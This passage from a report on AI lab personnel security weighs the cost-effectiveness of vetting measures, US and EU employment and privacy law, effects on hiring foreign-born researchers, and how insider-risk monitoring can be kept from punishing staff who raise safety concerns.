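yearly cost < (yearly chance of loss without the measure − yearly chance with it) × size of the loss

Suppose a theft costs the lab $500 million, roughly what it might spend developing a leading model. This could be too high, since the lab still has the model after someone copies it. It could also be far too low if the thief gives a rival the lead, or if the stolen model helps someone carry out a major cyberattack. The table therefore also uses a loss of $10 billion, which includes harm to people outside the lab. It shows the reduction each budget has to achieve.

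| | Loss of $500 million | Loss of $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Low budget, $2.5 million | 0.5 percentage points | 0.025 percentage points |
| High budget, $15.1 million | 3 percentage points | 0.15 percentage points |

If the yearly chance of a loss is 1 percent, then at the smaller figure the low budget is worthwhile only if it at least halves that chance, and the high budget would cost more than it saved even if it removed the danger completely. At the larger figure, the low budget has to prevent only one theft in 40 and the high budget about one in seven. A lab that counts only its own losses may therefore reasonably spend less on security than the public would want, which is an argument for regulators to set a minimum.

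The order of spending also matters, because two-person approval would leave less risk for the personnel measures to reduce. If it cut the chance of theft from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, it would save an average of $2.5 million a year at the smaller loss figure, several times what it costs. The low personnel budget would then break even only if it eliminated all the remaining risk. At the larger loss figure, that budget would still pay for itself by preventing one in 20 of the remaining thefts.

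A measure that does little can still pass this test if it is cheap. Psychological assessment of the 40 recruits costs about $100,000, including the delays it causes, so at the smaller loss figure it needs to lower the yearly chance of a loss by only 0.02 percentage points. But if the assessment leads staff to hide their troubles, it could raise that chance, and then it wouldn't be worth doing even if it were free.

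As with deliberate crashes, the losses are too rare for anyone to confirm these reductions by observation. The rule still shows what someone has to believe to recommend a measure. Justifying the larger budget requires assuming either a very large loss or a high chance of one.

### What employment and privacy law allows

Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, a US employer may not medically examine applicants or ask about disabilities before offering them a job. After making an offer, it may require an examination if everyone entering the same type of job has one. It must keep the results confidential, and if it withdraws an offer because of a disability, it must show that the reason is job-related and necessary for the business. Examinations of current employees must also be job-related and necessary for the business, so the employer usually needs evidence that the particular employee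 can't do the job or is a danger to people's safety.

Many psychological tests count as medical examinations. In 2005 a federal appeals court ruled that the MMPI did because it can reveal mental illness, even though the employer used it to choose managers. The example lab could therefore assess its 40 recruits after offering them jobs, but testing all 2,000 staff every year would be legally risky. Regulators accept periodic examinations for some police officers and firefighters, because an illness could make them physically dangerous at work. A lab might argue that access to model weights is just as sensitive, but the danger there is mainly theft.

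The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from requiring or requesting a lie detector test. The government can test employees of certain defense and intelligence contractors. A private employer can ask for a polygraph while investigating a specific loss, such as theft or industrial espionage, if the employee had access to what went missing and is under reasonable suspicion. Even then, the employer can't dismiss someone for a failed test without other evidence. The routine polygraphs that some advisers recommend to labs would therefore generally be illegal. Polygraphs are most informative when investigating a specific loss, which is the use the law permits.

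Background checks are less restricted. An employer that uses an outside firm needs the applicant's written permission and must show the applicant the report before rejecting them because of it. California restricts credit checks but exempts jobs with access to trade secrets, which would probably include the lab's 200 most sensitive jobs.

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employment discrimination by national origin. It exempts jobs that require a security clearance under federal law, but a lab's own vetting doesn't count as a clearance. A lab can ask everyone in a sensitive job about outside employers and approaches from any foreign government. Asking only staff born in China, or investigating them more often for the same answers, would risk a lawsuit. Export rules may also require a license before certain foreign nationals can use controlled technology, and a lab needs to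 apply those rules as written instead of using them as a reason to avoid foreign applicants.

European law is stricter about personal data. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, an employer needs a specific legal ground to handle health information, and an employee's consent is rarely enough, because someone who fears for their job can't freely refuse. An employer can handle criminal records only if national or EU law authorizes it. Airlines can rely on an aviation regulation that requires psychological assessment, but AI labs have no equivalent. A lab with a European office would have to assess the privacy risks of intensive monitoring before starting it, and tell staff what it collects. The EU's AI Act bans most systems that infer workers' emotions from their faces or voices.

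Confidential support fits these rules better than screening does, because staff choose to use it and an outside health professional can keep the records.

### The effect on hiring

AI labs depend heavily on people from other countries. MacroPolo, a think tank, used papers accepted at a major conference in 2022 to identify leading AI researchers at American institutions. About 38 percent had earned their first degrees in China and 37 percent in the United States. A first degree is only a rough guide to where someone was born, and many of these researchers have since become American citizens. But a lab that avoided people with foreign ties would lose access to more than half of this group.

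Government investigators charge more for such applicants, but the increase isn't prohibitive. DCSA adds $990 when a case needs inquiries abroad. If 40 percent of the example lab's recruits needed them, the extra cost would be about $158,000 a year.

Waiting for investigations to finish would cost a lab more than the investigations themselves. *What a Cleared Hire Really Costs*, an article by a job board for people with clearances, reports government figures showing that top secret investigations took an average of 57 days in early 2026, down from 163 days in mid-2025. The whole vetting process took 205 days for high-risk cases in the last quarter of 2025. If each of the 40 recruits to the most sensitive jobs spent eight weeks on other work and was half as useful as planned during that time, the lab would lose between $1.6 million and $3.2 million of work a year. A rival that vetted people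 faster might also hire them first.

Some candidates will refuse intrusive checks. Nobody has measured how many would refuse at an AI lab, so the following rates are guesses. If half of the 400 people the lab wants to hire were born abroad, and deep vetting put off 5 percent of American-born candidates and 15 percent of foreign-born ones, the lab would lose 40 of its first choices. If finding each replacement cost $100,000 in recruiting and delay, that would be another $4 million a year. With rates of 2 and 5 percent, the lab would lose 14 people and $1.4 million.

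Candidates born abroad have extra reasons to hesitate. Questions about relatives and travel take them longer to answer, and they may have seen colleagues fall under suspicion because of their nationality. Many also depend on an employer for their visa. After losing a job, someone on the common H-1B work visa generally has up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change status or leave the country, so a false accusation could make them lose their home as well as their income. The lab can reduce these burdens by limiting deep checks to the 200 most sensitive jobs, setting a deadline for each check, and letting candidates explain a finding before it makes a decision.

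### When the warning sign is an objection

Guides to insider risk have some justification for treating grievance as a warning sign, since it was a common motive among Americans who volunteered to spy. But an employee who thinks the lab is behaving dangerously may also be angry with managers, lose faith in the company and talk about leaving.

Two resignations in 2026 show how such objections can look from outside. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October. Digital Market Reports quoted him calling the company's culture "broken", and quoted OpenAI's reply that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when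 necessary. An insider risk program that scored staff on loyalty or morale might well have flagged both before they left.

Because few staff are real threats, nearly all of those who object to a lab's safety practices would be harmless, as would nearly all of those who fail a screening test. If the lab scared objectors into silence, it would also lose useful information, such as the warnings about weak security that OpenAI's staff gave their managers.

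California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some of these people. A developer of frontier models may not punish a covered employee for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the act. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and brief directors every quarter.

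SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who discovers a danger by chance may fall outside it. It also does not protect someone who goes to a journalist. California's general whistleblower law protects the engineer for reporting a suspected violation of law, but not for reporting a practice that is dangerous but legal. Federal trade secret law gives immunity to people who disclose a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law, so it leaves out legal dangers too. In the European Union, whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

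Monitoring can also reveal who used an anonymous reporting channel. If a report quotes an internal test result that only six people have opened, someone with the access logs may identify the report's author within minutes. The insider risk team is best able to do this, and it answers to the managers who may be accused in the report.

Labs have serious security reasons not to exempt their critics from monitoring. An exemption would give every insider an easy way to avoid it. A thief could file a safety complaint first and then describe any investigation as retaliation. A person who believes that a lab is endangering the world may feel justified in taking its weights or damaging its training, and a foreign intelligence service could encourage an unhappy employee to leak.

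Civil liberties advocates can answer that the lab has far more power than the employee and has its own motives for suspicion. The lab can describe criticism as a security problem, investigate until it finds a broken rule, and dismiss someone for a lapse that it ignores in others. This makes it hard for outsiders to judge OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers over confidential information. Even without such abuse, staff who know that investigators read their messages may stop putting concerns in writing, and visa holders would probably be among the first to stop.

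Much of the conflict between monitoring and open dissent disappears if investigators respond to actions rather than opinions. Suppose a researcher complains that the lab shortened a safety test, and a week later downloads 400 files of test results to a personal drive. The lab should not watch her more closely because she complained. The download should trigger an alert regardless, and the lab can suspend her access that day while keeping her on full pay.

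An outside lawyer would then decide how far the investigation could go, because the employee had recently filed a report. If she says she was collecting evidence for the attorney general, the lawyer can check what she took and whether she sent it anywhere else. She would have had less reason to copy confidential files to a personal drive if the lab had offered another way to preserve evidence, such as a sealed archive that managers can't alter and that the lawyer can give to a regulator.

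The lab also needs to watch its investigators. It can record every search they make, forbid them to try to identify who wrote a protected report, and have an outside auditor examine the records each year. The auditor could compare the people under investigation with the whole workforce. If 10 percent of staff had raised safety concerns and the lab investigated 20 people, about two of the 20 should be people who had raised concerns. Six or more would happen by chance only about 1 percent of the time. That result would give the auditor good reason to read their files, though it would not prove retaliation, since staff who raise concerns may also handle sensitive documents more often. The same comparison by national origin could reveal bias against foreign-born staff before it led to a lawsuit.
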